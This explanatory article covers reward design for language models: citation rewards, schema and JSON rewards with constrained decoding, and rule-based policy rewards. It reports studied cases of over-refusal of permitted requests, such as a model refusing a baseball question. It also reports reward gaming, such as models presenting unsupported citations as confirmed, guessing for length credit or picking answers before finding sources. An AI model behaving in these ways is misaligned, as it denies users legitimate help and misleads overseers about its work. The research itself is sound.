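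Sim and colleagues trained three small models, each in a version that reasons step by step before answering and an "instruct" version that doesn't. They measured the results with Trust-Score, the average of F1 scores for correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations. Across three sets of questions, Trust-Score rose by an average of 11.5 points for the reasoning versions and 7.0 for the instruct versions. The instruct version of Qwen3-8B did especially well on ASQA, a set of factual questions, where its refusal score rose from 42.0 to 66.7 and its citation score from 74.7 to 88.0.

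Two failures don't show up in the averages. On ASQA, training the instruct version of Qwen3-4B lowered its answer correctness from 62.5 to 51.3 and its overall Trust-Score from 58.2 to 55.5. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B answered between 1% and 4% of questions before training and all of them after training, including the unanswerable ones. Its refusal scores on the three question sets were then 39.2, 22.8 and 17.2, the same scores a program that never refuses would get.

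Sim and colleagues attribute this to answering without reasoning. That can't be the full explanation, because the instruct version of Qwen3-8B didn't reason either and learned to refuse quite well. Saturation seems more likely to me, but the paper doesn't test it.

Every question in stage 1 is answerable, so a model never gains reward by refusing. If it enters stage 2 always answering, all eight of its rollouts for an unanswerable question get a refusal reward of zero, and GRPO has no differences in that reward to learn from. The refusal reward therefore works only if the model still refuses sometimes. Skipping stage 1 isn't an obvious fix, because training on both stages beat training on stage 2 alone in seven of nine comparisons.

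The penalty for bad citations also affects refusals. When Sim and colleagues removed it, both Qwen3 models answered nearly every question, and Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, fell from 68.0 to 22.8. Without the penalty, a correct answer with a bad citation earns 0.5 instead of nothing, which raises the average reward for answering. The smaller model's Trust-Score improved slightly without the penalty, so the best setting seems to depend on the model.

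For the instruct models, imitating GPT-4 was often better than Ground-GRPO. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 GPT-4 examples gave a Trust-Score of 60.8 on QAMPARI, against 44.0 for Ground-GRPO. On ELI5, which asks for long explanations, Ground-GRPO scored higher, at 54.7 against 43.0. Running Ground-GRPO after the fine-tuning raised scores on ELI5 by an average of about 4 points but lowered them on QAMPARI by nearly 10. One explanation in the paper is that the strict reward led the models to list only one or two safe answers when the documents contained more.

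Some refusals also contradicted the model's own reasoning. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one trained model identified Josef Bican in its reasoning, with 805 goals and two sources to cite, but its final response was an apology for not finding an answer. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the final decision improved agreement by an average of 8%, but Trust-Score fell slightly.

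### Every claim in a report

Ground-GRPO checks citations only on statements that contain a known answer, and a research report has no such list of answers. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, first released in November 2025, trained Qwen3-8B to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. Most of the reward comes from rubrics that a language model writes for each question and updates during training. A separate citation reward scores the report claim by claim:

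1. A language model extracts the claims from the report, along with the search snippets that each one cites.
2. If a claim has citations, an LLM judge reads all its snippets together and sets recall, r, to 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. It sets precision, p, to 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't.
3. If a claim has no citations, p is 1. The judge decides whether the claim needed a citation, and sets r to 0 if it did and 1 if it didn't.
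4. Each claim scores f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0.

The citation reward is then

r_cit = 0.6 × (mean of f) + 0.4 × (share of cited snippet IDs that are real)

Here is how it would score a longer version of the headphones reply:

| Claim | Evidence | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have until 14 June | The order record and help page together support it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The shop pays for return postage | The cited page says the customer pays | 0 | 1 | 0 |
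| Refunds take five days and go to your card | The cited page mentions only the five days | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Refunds are available for 30 days | No citation, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| You asked about your headphones | No citation, and it needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean of f is 0.53, and all the snippet IDs are real, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 = 0.72. That is quite high for a reply that makes a false promise about postage. A report gets 0.4 just for citing snippets that exist, even if none of them supports its claims, and harmless claims that need no source pull the mean up.

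The precision term p rarely changes a claim's score. Snippets that support a claim are almost always relevant to it, so p is nearly always 1 when r is above 0, and when r is 0 the claim scores 0 whatever p is. As in VeriCite, a useless citation next to a good one also doesn't lower the score.

Even so, citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose by 25.2 points and citation recall by 20.0 between the start and end of reinforcement learning. The benchmark used a different judge from the one in training, so the model hadn't simply learned to score well with the training judge. The average score on four report-writing benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9.

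Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They switched it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. They also split one training run into a branch with the citation reward and a branch without it. The two branches performed comparably, which the researchers take as evidence that the rubrics drive the gains.

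That seems right for the overall quality of the reports. But citations got worse during the long stretch without the citation reward, which suggests that a model can become worse at citing when it isn't rewarded for doing it well. This isn't proof, because no parallel run kept the reward on throughout. Still, a developer who cares about citations shouldn't take the branching experiment as a reason to leave the reward out.

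### Linked evidence

Citation rewards can also change how an agent looks for answers. Developers often train search agents on artificial questions that chain many facts together, and reward only the final answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that this training encourages shortcuts.

One of their training questions is about who took over a scenic riverside road in the early 1970s. Its clues start with a charity that raises money for three health organizations, then lead through a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", a city known for its stone buildings, a bus depot and a major highway. An agent trained only on final answers recognized the road from the last clues and correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul for the city but moved on without identifying it as Kingston, Ontario, and still earned the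 full reward. Relying on the last clues fails on questions where they fit several answers.

Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) give credit for the steps in between:

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent has to identify.
2. An LLM judge checks whether the agent's final response names them.
3. The judge checks whether the pages cited in the response support each fact, with the names filled in.
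4. A program checks that each supported fact connects to the final answer through a chain of shared names. This stops an agent from collecting credit for true facts about unrelated things.

The rubric reward, R_r, is the share of facts that pass every step. C-GRPO, the training algorithm, combines it with the outcome reward R_o, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise:

R = (1 − α)·R_o + α·R_o·(R_r / highest R_r in the group)

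With α set to 0.3, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever it cites, and a correct one earns 0.7 plus a bonus of up to 0.3.

The bonus matters most when every rollout in a group is correct, because plain GRPO then provides no training signal. Suppose four correct rollouts satisfy 8, 8, 4 and 4 of the 10 facts in a question. With the bonus, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, as large as if two answers had been wrong. But if all four rollouts take the same shortcut, they get the same bonus, and nothing discourages the shortcut.

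Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and tested them on four benchmarks of difficult web searches. They limited each rollout to 64,000 tokens during training and tested the models with both that limit and one of 128,000. The table gives the average score across the four benchmarks.

| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
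| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, final answers only | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

Rewarding only final answers helped at the limit used in training, but at twice that limit it left both models slightly worse than before training. This fits the idea that they had learned to stop searching early. The models trained with C-GRPO improved at both limits.

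The comparison with plain GRPO changes only the reward, so this is the best evidence of the four that a citation reward itself made a difference. The size of the difference is less certain, because the smaller model beat plain GRPO by 8 points with α at 0.3, but by about 2 with α at 0.1 and 4 with α at 0.5. These settings were compared on the same four benchmarks as the main results, so the larger gain at 0.3 may be partly due to luck.

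The results also depend on how the reward is designed. Without the check that facts connect to the answer, the smaller model's average score at 128,000 tokens fell from 36.6 to 31.9. When wrong answers could also earn the rubric reward, it fell to 27.1, below the score before reinforcement learning. In groups with few correct answers, that reward gave some wrong answers a positive advantage, so training reinforced them.

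The effect on the citations themselves was modest. On questions that all the agents solved, the larger model cited an average of 3.8 pages and satisfied 4.5 of about 10 facts before reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO lowered these figures to 3.5 and 4.0. C-GRPO raised them to 4.3 and 5.2, which still left about half of the facts unproven by the reward's standard.

A showcase example in the paper also has a flaw. The question describes a spy whose cover was blown to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The agent trained with C-GRPO found an article in which an old acquaintance recognized the spy in Shanghai. It noted the mismatch in its reasoning but cited the article anyway, and its response presented the clue as confirmed. The final answer was correct. A careful judge would reject the cited fact, and the paper's judge seems fairly careful. It agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 facts,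 though these came from only ten runs.

### What each reward leaves out

| Reward | What a model can get wrong at no cost |
|---|---|
| Existence only | The cited paper is off topic or contradicts the claim |
| Ground-GRPO | Statements that don't contain the reference answer have bad citations or none |
| DR Tulu's citation reward | A good citation comes with several useless ones |
| CaRR | A claim cites the wrong page, but another cited page supports it |

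Suppose the shop's reply cites the delivery page for the refund limit and the refund page for the delivery time. The existence check passes both citations because both pages are real. CaRR would probably also pass them, because it pools all the cited pages before checking any facts. Ground-GRPO would catch the wrong citation for the refund limit if the limit is the reference answer, but not the one for the delivery time. DR Tulu's reward would catch both.

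The rewards also differ in how they treat a model that can't find an answer. Ground-GRPO rewards it for saying so. Under CaRR, admitting this earns 0, the same as a wrong guess, but a guess might be right. One agent trained on final answers alone couldn't identify the journalist in the spy question, so it picked an American novelist, cited his Wikipedia page and answered "American", when the correct answer was Australian. C-GRPO increases the reward for well-supported answers but adds no penalty for a guess like this.

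None of the four rewards tests whether the model used the source it cites, so a model can still earn full credit by settling on an answer first and then finding a source to support it. Another method, Proof-of-Use, tries to reward the model directly for using evidence.

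## How is structured output scored, and what does training add to constrained decoding?

Unlike citation support, schema validity is something that a program can settle exactly, but a valid output can still contain the wrong information.

### Four outputs for one invoice

JSON stores data as named fields with values. A JSON Schema is a second document, also written in JSON, that describes which fields an object must have, what type each value must be and which values it may take. As Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, explain, it has become the standard way to specify a format for a model's output. Suppose a company wants a model to read invoices and pass the total and the currency to its accounting software. The schema could be:

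```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["total", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "total": {"type": "number"},
    "currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"]}
  }
}
```

The output must be an object with exactly these two fields. The total has to be a number, and the currency has to be one of the three codes. The next invoice is for €240.50, and the model could respond in several ways:

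| Output | Parses as JSON? | Fits the schema? | Matches the invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"total": 240.50, "currency": "EUR"` | No, the closing brace is missing | No | Nothing to compare |
| `{"total": "240.50", "currency": "EUR"}` | Yes | No, the quotation marks turn the total into text | Only the currency |
| `{"total": 204.50, "currency": "EUR"}` | Yes | Yes | Only the currency |
| `{"total": 240.50, "currency": "EUR"}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

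The last two outputs both pass schema validation, because 204.50 is also a number. A stricter schema could reject negative totals, but it could reject 204.50 only if it contained the right total, which would make it an answer key. To reward correct content, a developer needs a reference answer or some other check on the values.

Models can fit a schema far more often than they fill it in correctly. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models an image, a schema and an instruction, such as saving the details of a poster. GPT-5's outputs fitted the schema 96% of the time, but only 12% had every field right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 98% and 19%. The scoring rejects some correct values that are worded differently from the reference, so the 12% and 19% understate how good the models were, but a developer who tracked only validity would still have thought the task was almost solved.

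### Why give partial credit?

The simplest reward for form is 1 if the output fits the schema and 0 if it doesn't. This works badly for a model that rarely produces valid output. If 2% of its outputs are valid and training samples eight rollouts per prompt, about 85% of these groups of eight contain no valid output and so provide no training signal.

A graded reward separates better failures from worse ones. Feng and colleagues trained a model with this one:

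- −0.1 if the output doesn't parse
- 0.8 × m² if it parses but doesn't fit the schema
- m² if it fits the schema

Here m is the share of the reference answer's fields that the output gets right. Squaring m makes each additional correct field worth more than the previous one. Raising m from 40% to 50% adds 0.09 to the reward of a valid output, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19.

With exact matching, the four invoice outputs earn −0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 1. Suppose that in another group, two outputs lack the closing brace, one has the total in quotation marks, and one has the wrong total. If only a fully correct object earned a reward, all four would get 0. The graded rewards give advantages of about −1.0, −1.0, +0.8 and +1.1, so the model learns to close its braces.

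The model also learns to write the wrong total, 204.50, which has the largest advantage in the group. This does little harm if the model sometimes finds the right total, because the correct output will score higher whenever both appear. If it never finds the right total, training reinforces the mistake. Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues gave their search agent partial credit for wrong answers.

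### Partial credit for form

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, focused on form. They downloaded 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public schema collection, and kept 40,706 that were valid and complete. These are much harder than the invoice schema, with an average length of about 36,000 characters. Lu and colleagues used them to build a benchmark, SchemaBench, with three main kinds of task:

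- **Complex schemas.** The model writes any JSON object that fits the schema.
- **Custom formats.** The model also follows a rule in a field's description, such as encoding a given phrase in base64.
- **Escaping.** The model copies a string full of quotation marks and backslashes without breaking the JSON.

GPT-4o passed 84% of the first kind, 62% of the second and 37% of the third.

Lu and colleagues wanted to fine-tune models on good examples, but neither automatic generators nor prompting gave them enough valid JSON for the complex schemas. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model produces the outputs and the validator only has to score them.

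Lu and colleagues' validator computes the share of an output's tokens that are correct. If the JSON doesn't parse, the validator splits the text at the error and checks the rest, so a long object with a missing comma doesn't lose credit for everything else. Training combines this score with one from a learned reward model. It also encourages the model to write comments about the structure as it writes the output, a technique they call Thoughts of Structure. The validator ignores these comments.

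The table shows the overall pass rate on the three tasks, using 3,746 schemas that Lu and colleagues had kept out of training.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Schema reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |

These gains are large, but the graded validator may not account for most of them. In a shorter experiment with the smaller model, an all-or-nothing reward raised the score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Replacing that reward with the graded validator gave 35.6%, while keeping the all-or-nothing reward and adding the comments gave 44.9%. Planning the structure therefore helped about three times as much as partial credit. The experiment stopped after 10,000 samples, so it doesn't show whether the same would hold in a full run.

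The bigger limitation is that the first task accepts any object that fits the schema. If the invoice schema were in the benchmark, a total of 7 would pass, because there is no invoice to check it against. The gains show that the models got better at matching the schema, but are little evidence of whether they would fill in the right values.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could still answer mathematics and general knowledge questions in JSON. Their scores differed from the original models' by −5 to +8 points, with no clear pattern. Some of the scores look odd. For example, the original Llama 3.1 8B gets 85.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while GPT-4o gets 41.4%.

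### Partial credit for content

If a developer has reference answers, the reward can also depend on the values. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn free text, such as old production records, into JSON. One of their rewards is the average of two numbers:

R = (matching fields / all fields + shorter length / longer length) / 2

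The first fraction is the number of fields that have the same value in the output and the reference, divided by the number of fields that appear in either. The second compares the sizes of the two objects. An output that doesn't parse scores 0.

The length term can reward wrong values. Suppose the model returns a total of 999.99 and the currency USD for our €240.50 invoice. Both values are wrong, but the object is the right size, so it earns 0.5. An output with only the correct total also earns about 0.5, because it has half the fields and is about half as long.

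The length term also encourages guessing. If the model can read the total but not the currency, leaving the currency out scores about 0.5, while guessing the wrong one scores 0.75. In a longer document, a model could earn length credit by repeating one line item until the object was long enough.

One possible reason to include length in the score is that the matching compares only the outermost fields. The documents in this project have nested sections, so one wrong word deep in a section makes the whole outer field count as wrong. Including length gives some credit to an output that is nearly right. Comparing the inner fields one by one, as Feng and colleagues do, would also give partial credit, without rewarding filler.

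The trained model matched an average of 62% of fields on a benchmark of 6,500 records, against 41% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, Agarwal and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves and fine-tuned the model on 10,000 worked examples after reinforcement learning. They don't report a score for reinforcement learning alone, so it isn't clear how much this reward contributed.

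Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, used a sum of separate rewards to train Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON:

| Component | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|
| The output parses | 1 |
| All the required field names appear | 1 |
| The values share words with the reference answer | Up to 0.5 |
| The output is in a labelled code block | Up to 0.4 |
| The length is outside a set range | −0.01 |

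None of these components checks types or allowed values. The invoice output with its total in quotation marks parses, has both field names and contains the right words, so it would score as high as the correct output. The output with the wrong total would lose only about 0.25, because form counts for much more than content in the score.

Hu and Wu removed three of the reward components one at a time. Without the reward for parsing, the share of outputs that parsed fell from 92% to 68%. Without the reward for field names, their measure of structural accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, although 91% of outputs still parsed. Removing the code-block reward had smaller effects. Each of the two main components seems to have improved little beyond what it measured, which is a good reason to check every property that matters. Content accuracy stayed between 83% and 85% in every run, but no run left out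 the content reward, so the experiment doesn't show what that reward did.

Parsing improved first and content later, which is one argument for rewarding format early in training. Hu and Wu also report good results on mathematics and tool-use tasks and present them as evidence of transfer to new schemas, but they caution that the model may struggle with entirely new schemas unless it is retrained. Lu and colleagues' test on thousands of held-out schemas is better evidence that this kind of skill can transfer.

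Feng and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they trained the same 3B model on the same 14,000 examples with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | Fits the schema | Fields correct | Every field correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 14,000 examples | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 14,000 examples | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |
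| Supervised fine-tuning, 50,000 examples | 85.8% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 86.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |

Although this reward depends heavily on the values, reinforcement learning mostly improved the form of the output. Feng and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to learn much from its own outputs. If it can't read a blurry total, none of its rollouts will contain the right number, so there is no correct answer to reinforce. The examples for supervised fine-tuning came from stronger models that could often read such totals.

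This may also explain why reinforcement learning was the better method in Lu and colleagues' experiments and the worse one in Feng and colleagues'. Lu and colleagues had few good examples to imitate, but a model that occasionally writes valid JSON can learn from its own successes. Feng and colleagues had plenty of good examples for reading images, but their model rarely succeeded on its own.

Their reward counts only the fields in the reference answer, so an output can include extra invented fields without lowering its score, unless the schema forbids them.

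### What does constrained decoding guarantee?

Constrained decoding enforces a format without training. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. A program called a grammar engine works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The model then picks from the remaining tokens.

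For the invoice, the engine blocks a quotation mark after `"total":` because the value has to be a number. In the currency field, it allows only text that can lead to EUR, GBP or USD. It also prevents the model from stopping before the closing brace. These constraints make the first two outputs in the invoice table impossible.

The strongest argument for constrained decoding is that it guarantees valid output, even from a weak model or one that has never seen the schema, as long as the engine handles the schema correctly and the model has enough tokens to finish. Training can only make invalid outputs rarer. In Hu and Wu's experiment, 92% of the trained model's outputs parsed, compared with 100% when they instead used Qwen3-4B with the grammar engine Outlines.

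Hu and Wu prefer training because Outlines cut the model's speed from about 91 tokens per second to 15. But the slowdown depends on the engine. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Outlines needed 3 to 8 seconds to prepare a typical schema and then took two to three times as long per token as the model alone. Another engine, Guidance, needed almost no preparation and sped up generation, taking 6.4 milliseconds per token instead of 15.4 on one set of schemas. It can skip ahead when the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of a required field. These measurements date from early 2025, and the engines have probably changed since.

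A more serious limitation is that engines don't support every feature of JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines on them. They distinguish schemas that an engine accepts from those for which its outputs are valid. The best engine handled twice as many schemas as the worst.

The engines also failed in different ways. The commercial ones, from OpenAI and Google, covered the fewest schemas but were very reliable on those they accepted. Outlines accepted schemas that it then couldn't process in time. For example, it could take between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process a limit on the length of a list.

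An engine can also be too strict. Geng and colleagues define true coverage as allowing every output that fits the schema and blocking every one that doesn't. They note that this is nearly impossible to measure because most schemas permit infinitely many outputs. Testing only for invalid outputs won't reveal that an engine blocks some valid ones, which might include the right answer.

Even on supported schemas, the guarantee may not hold in practice. Feng and colleagues compared the structured-output modes of six OpenAI and Google models with ordinary prompts, using only schemas that both companies supported. For four of the six models, the structured-output mode produced fewer valid outputs than prompting did. GPT-5's outputs were valid 95.0% of the time in this mode and 99.7% of the time with a prompt. They don't explain the difference, but refusals or outputs cut off at the length limit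 could be part of it.

### Does it make the answers worse?

Researchers have disagreed about whether constrained decoding harms the content of an answer. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can't do so under certain conditions.

Suppose that when the model reaches the invoice total, it has a 45% chance of writing 240.50, a 15% chance of writing 204.50 and a 40% chance of starting with a quotation mark. The engine blocks the quotation mark and scales up the remaining probabilities. The right total now has a 75% chance (45/60) and the wrong one 25% (15/60). In general, if the schema permits the correct answer, its probability becomes

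P(correct, constrained) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens at step t on the way to the correct answer. No Z can be greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall.

In this example, the constraint moved probability away from invalid outputs but didn't help the model read the invoice. The right total is three times as likely as the wrong one with or without the constraint.

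The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, but ours doesn't if an invoice is in Swiss francs. Without the constraint, the model might write CHF, and the validator would reject the output and alert someone. With it, the model has to choose one of the three listed currencies, and the mistake enters the accounts undetected. Adding an "other" option to the schema would fix this.

The proof also assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, but asking for JSON often changes both. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names. Qwen3-1.7B got 45% right when it had to reason inside a JSON field, but 69% when it reasoned freely and a second step put the answer into JSON. Five of the six models in this comparison did better with free reasoning.

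Constrained decoding raised the scores of all six models by 1 to 3 points when Nguyen and colleagues kept the reasoning, prompt and format the same and changed only whether the engine blocked tokens. Across their experiments, rules about the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters, produced more consistent gains than enforcing the braces and quotation marks. *The Format Tax* (2026) likewise found only a small gap between constrained and unconstrained decoding under the same prompt, and concluded that most of the loss arises before decoding. Geng and colleagues had earlier reported improvements of up to 4% on tasks such as school mathematics.

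The strongest contrary evidence, that constrained decoding can make answers less accurate, comes from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which tested models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, a strict answer-only schema raised validity from 62% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the correct answers produced without the schema were in malformed JSON. If we count only correct answers that software could use, the share was 12.0% without the schema and 11.0% with it, which is hardly a difference.

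The more worrying change is that valid outputs with wrong answers rose from about half of all outputs to 89%. Software can reject an output that doesn't parse and try again, but a parsing check won't catch a wrong answer in valid JSON.

Ray's second experiment is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. All its outputs were valid with or without the constraint, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the constraint. Almost all of the additional errors were wrong durations. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model scheduled 180 minutes.

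If the model already writes valid entries every time, the engine should have little to block, so a 43.5-point fall suggests that something else changed. The engine may have forced a field order or spacing that the model wouldn't have chosen, or it may have a bug that affects numbers. Ray didn't isolate the cause. In a separate check, SmolLM2's score changed between two engines, so the choice of engine can affect results. The calendar result is a good reason to test a setup before relying on it, but it is weak evidence that blocking tokens is harmful in general.

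In Feng and colleagues' comparison, all six commercial models got fewer fields right with the structured-output mode than with a prompt, by 2 to 5 percentage points. This result is also hard to interpret, because the two methods may present the schema to the model differently and outsiders can't check whether they do.

Constrained decoding seems safe for simple formats if the model can reason first. Ray makes a similar recommendation after a small experiment in which reasoning freely and then formatting the answer gave 41% accuracy, compared with 27% for a strict answer-only schema. The effect with complex schemas is less clear, because Nguyen and colleagues tested only simple ones.

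### What can training still add?

If an engine can guarantee the form, training mainly needs to improve the content. The company with the invoices could also use the engine during training, so that every rollout fits the schema. Every rollout would then earn the full reward for validity, and only the reward for correct values would differ between rollouts. This would keep the model from spending most of its training on braces and quotation marks, which Feng and colleagues' model may have done, but it wouldn't help with totals the model can't read.

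Training can also teach rules that a constrained decoding engine can't enforce. JSON Schema has no keyword for requiring that an invoice total equal the sum of its line items, but a short program can check this and reward correct outputs. The same applies to rules that a schema states only in ordinary language, which an engine that reads only the formal part of the schema would ignore. On SchemaBench's custom-format tasks, reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33% to 79%, compared with 47% for supervised fine-tuning.

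A third use of training is teaching the model to choose the right tool call. When an agent calls a tool, it writes a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments. A constrained decoding engine can ensure that the tool exists and the arguments have the right types, but not that the agent picked the right tool or needed one. If the schema has no option for "no tool", the engine will force a call even when none is appropriate.

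Lu and colleagues tested their models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.6% with its official tool-calling format, 52.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 70.1% after reinforcement learning. Most of the gap between the two trained models came from requests that none of the available tools could handle. The fine-tuned model usually called a tool anyway and got only 25% of these requests right, while the model trained with reinforcement learning got 66% right. However, the model trained with reinforcement learning also missed more of the requests that did need a tool. The smaller Llama model did better with supervised fine-tuning, scoring 64.1% against 57.0% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's choice of tool calls, but this experiment doesn't show that it reliably does.

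The headphones reply involves a similar choice. A schema can limit the action to a refund, store credit or nothing, and an engine can guarantee that the model picks one of them. The right action depends on the shop's written policy.

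## How can a written policy be turned into a reward?

Most written policies mix rules about what a model may say with rules about what it may do. An online shop might tell its model not to lecture customers and not to refund purchases more than 30 days old. A judge has to assess whether a reply lectures the customer, but a program can enforce the refund rule by inspecting each refund call before it runs.

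For both kinds of rule, someone has to turn a sentence into a condition that a judge or a program can test, and the condition rarely means quite the same as the sentence. For example, the airline policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that converts policy text into gates. The system turned this sentence into a gate that blocks the tool for updating a reservation's flights whenever the reservation is in basic economy.

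But agents also use that tool to change the cabin, which another part of the policy allows for basic economy passengers. The rule therefore refuses upgrades that the policy permits. In a sample of calls that the gate would have refused, this rule accounted for 15, all of them attempts to change only the cabin. At least four were false rejects. An LLM judge objected to the other 11 for reasons that the rule doesn't test, such as how the agent had presented the price.

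Comparing the automatic rules with hand-written ones didn't reveal the mistake. The hand-written rules blocked all 228 of the airline calls that the automatic rules blocked, partly because the sentence was translated the same way in both sets.

Turning a sentence into a condition can also mean choosing between two readings of it. The airline policy tells agents to list the details of a change and get the customer's confirmation. A program can detect that the customer said yes, but not whether the agent listed the details first. The check must also either require a separate yes for each change or let one yes cover several changes announced together. Of the changes made by an agent without a gate, 66.3% broke the policy on the first reading and 36.8% on the second. A reward based on the first reading would therefore penalize many actions that the second allows.

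### Rules about speech

Mu and colleagues developed Rule Based Rewards in 2024 to train chatbots on a detailed safety policy. The policy assigns each request one of three ideal responses. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who asks about methods of self-harm should get a soft refusal, which also shows empathy and encourages the user to seek help. The model should comply with all other requests, including borderline ones.

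The method turns this policy into a reward in six steps:

1. Researchers break the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "criticizes the user's request".
2. They decide which propositions are good or bad for each type of response. A hard refusal must contain an apology and must not be judgmental.
3. An LLM judge reads a response and assigns each proposition a probability of being true.
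4. A program multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to fall into each of five classes, which run from ideal to containing disallowed content.
5. A language model writes four responses of known quality to each training request. For a request that the model should refuse, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. A fitting program then looks for weights that rank the four correctly.
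6. During reinforcement learning, the weighted sum is added to the score from a reward model that measures only helpfulness.

The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is one of the probabilities from steps 3 and 4, and each w is its weight. There are 18 to 23 of them, depending on the type of response. To find the weights, the fitting program minimizes the average of

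max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

over pairs of responses to the same request. This loss is zero only when the better response wins by at least 1.

Suppose the reward model gives 2 points to a response containing working malware and 1 point to a polite refusal. The loss is then 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. Add one feature, the probability that the response contains disallowed content, which the judge estimates at 0.95 for the malware and 0.05 for the refusal. With a weight of −3, the malware scores 2 − 2.85 = −0.85 and the refusal scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The refusal now scores 1.7 higher, so the loss is zero. If the reward model had scored the malware much higher, the weight would need to be more negative, which is why the method fits the weights to a particular reward model. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead, their models generally over-refused more.

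Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Developers can test the reward before training by counting how often it ranks a flawed response above the ideal one. With the largest judge, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for requests that the model should answer. With the smallest judge, the rates were 5.2% and 32.7%. A weak judge is therefore less reliable on permitted requests, and models trained with smaller judges did refuse more of them.

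The table compares three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Human evaluators produced the first two columns. The last column comes from an automatic check of responses to unsafe requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Permitted requests answered | Safe responses on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
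| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of the permitted requests. When a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it replied with an apology and a refusal. The model trained with Rule Based Rewards answered the question. It was slightly less safe but refused far fewer permitted requests.

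Mu and colleagues summarize the first two columns with an F1 score, which is 97.1 for their method and 91.7 for human labels. The score weights safety and helpfulness equally, which many developers would not do. The model trained only for helpfulness scores 95.8, even though almost a third of its responses on WildChat were unsafe.

The human labels may also have been worse than necessary. The first model trained on them refused every permitted request in the test, because the annotators had rated too few unnecessary refusals as bad. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals and retrained, and the table shows the results of this second attempt. The same problem may explain some of the remaining over-refusal. A fairer conclusion is that explicit rules are easier to correct. A developer can edit a wrong rule and rerun the judge, while wrong labels may have to be collected again.

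*AutoRule* uses automatically generated rules instead of hand-written ones. A reasoning model generates explanations of why people preferred one response to another, and a language model extracts general rules from these explanations and merges them into one list. During training, a judge checks each response against the list, and the reward is the reward model's score plus the share of rules that the response satisfies.

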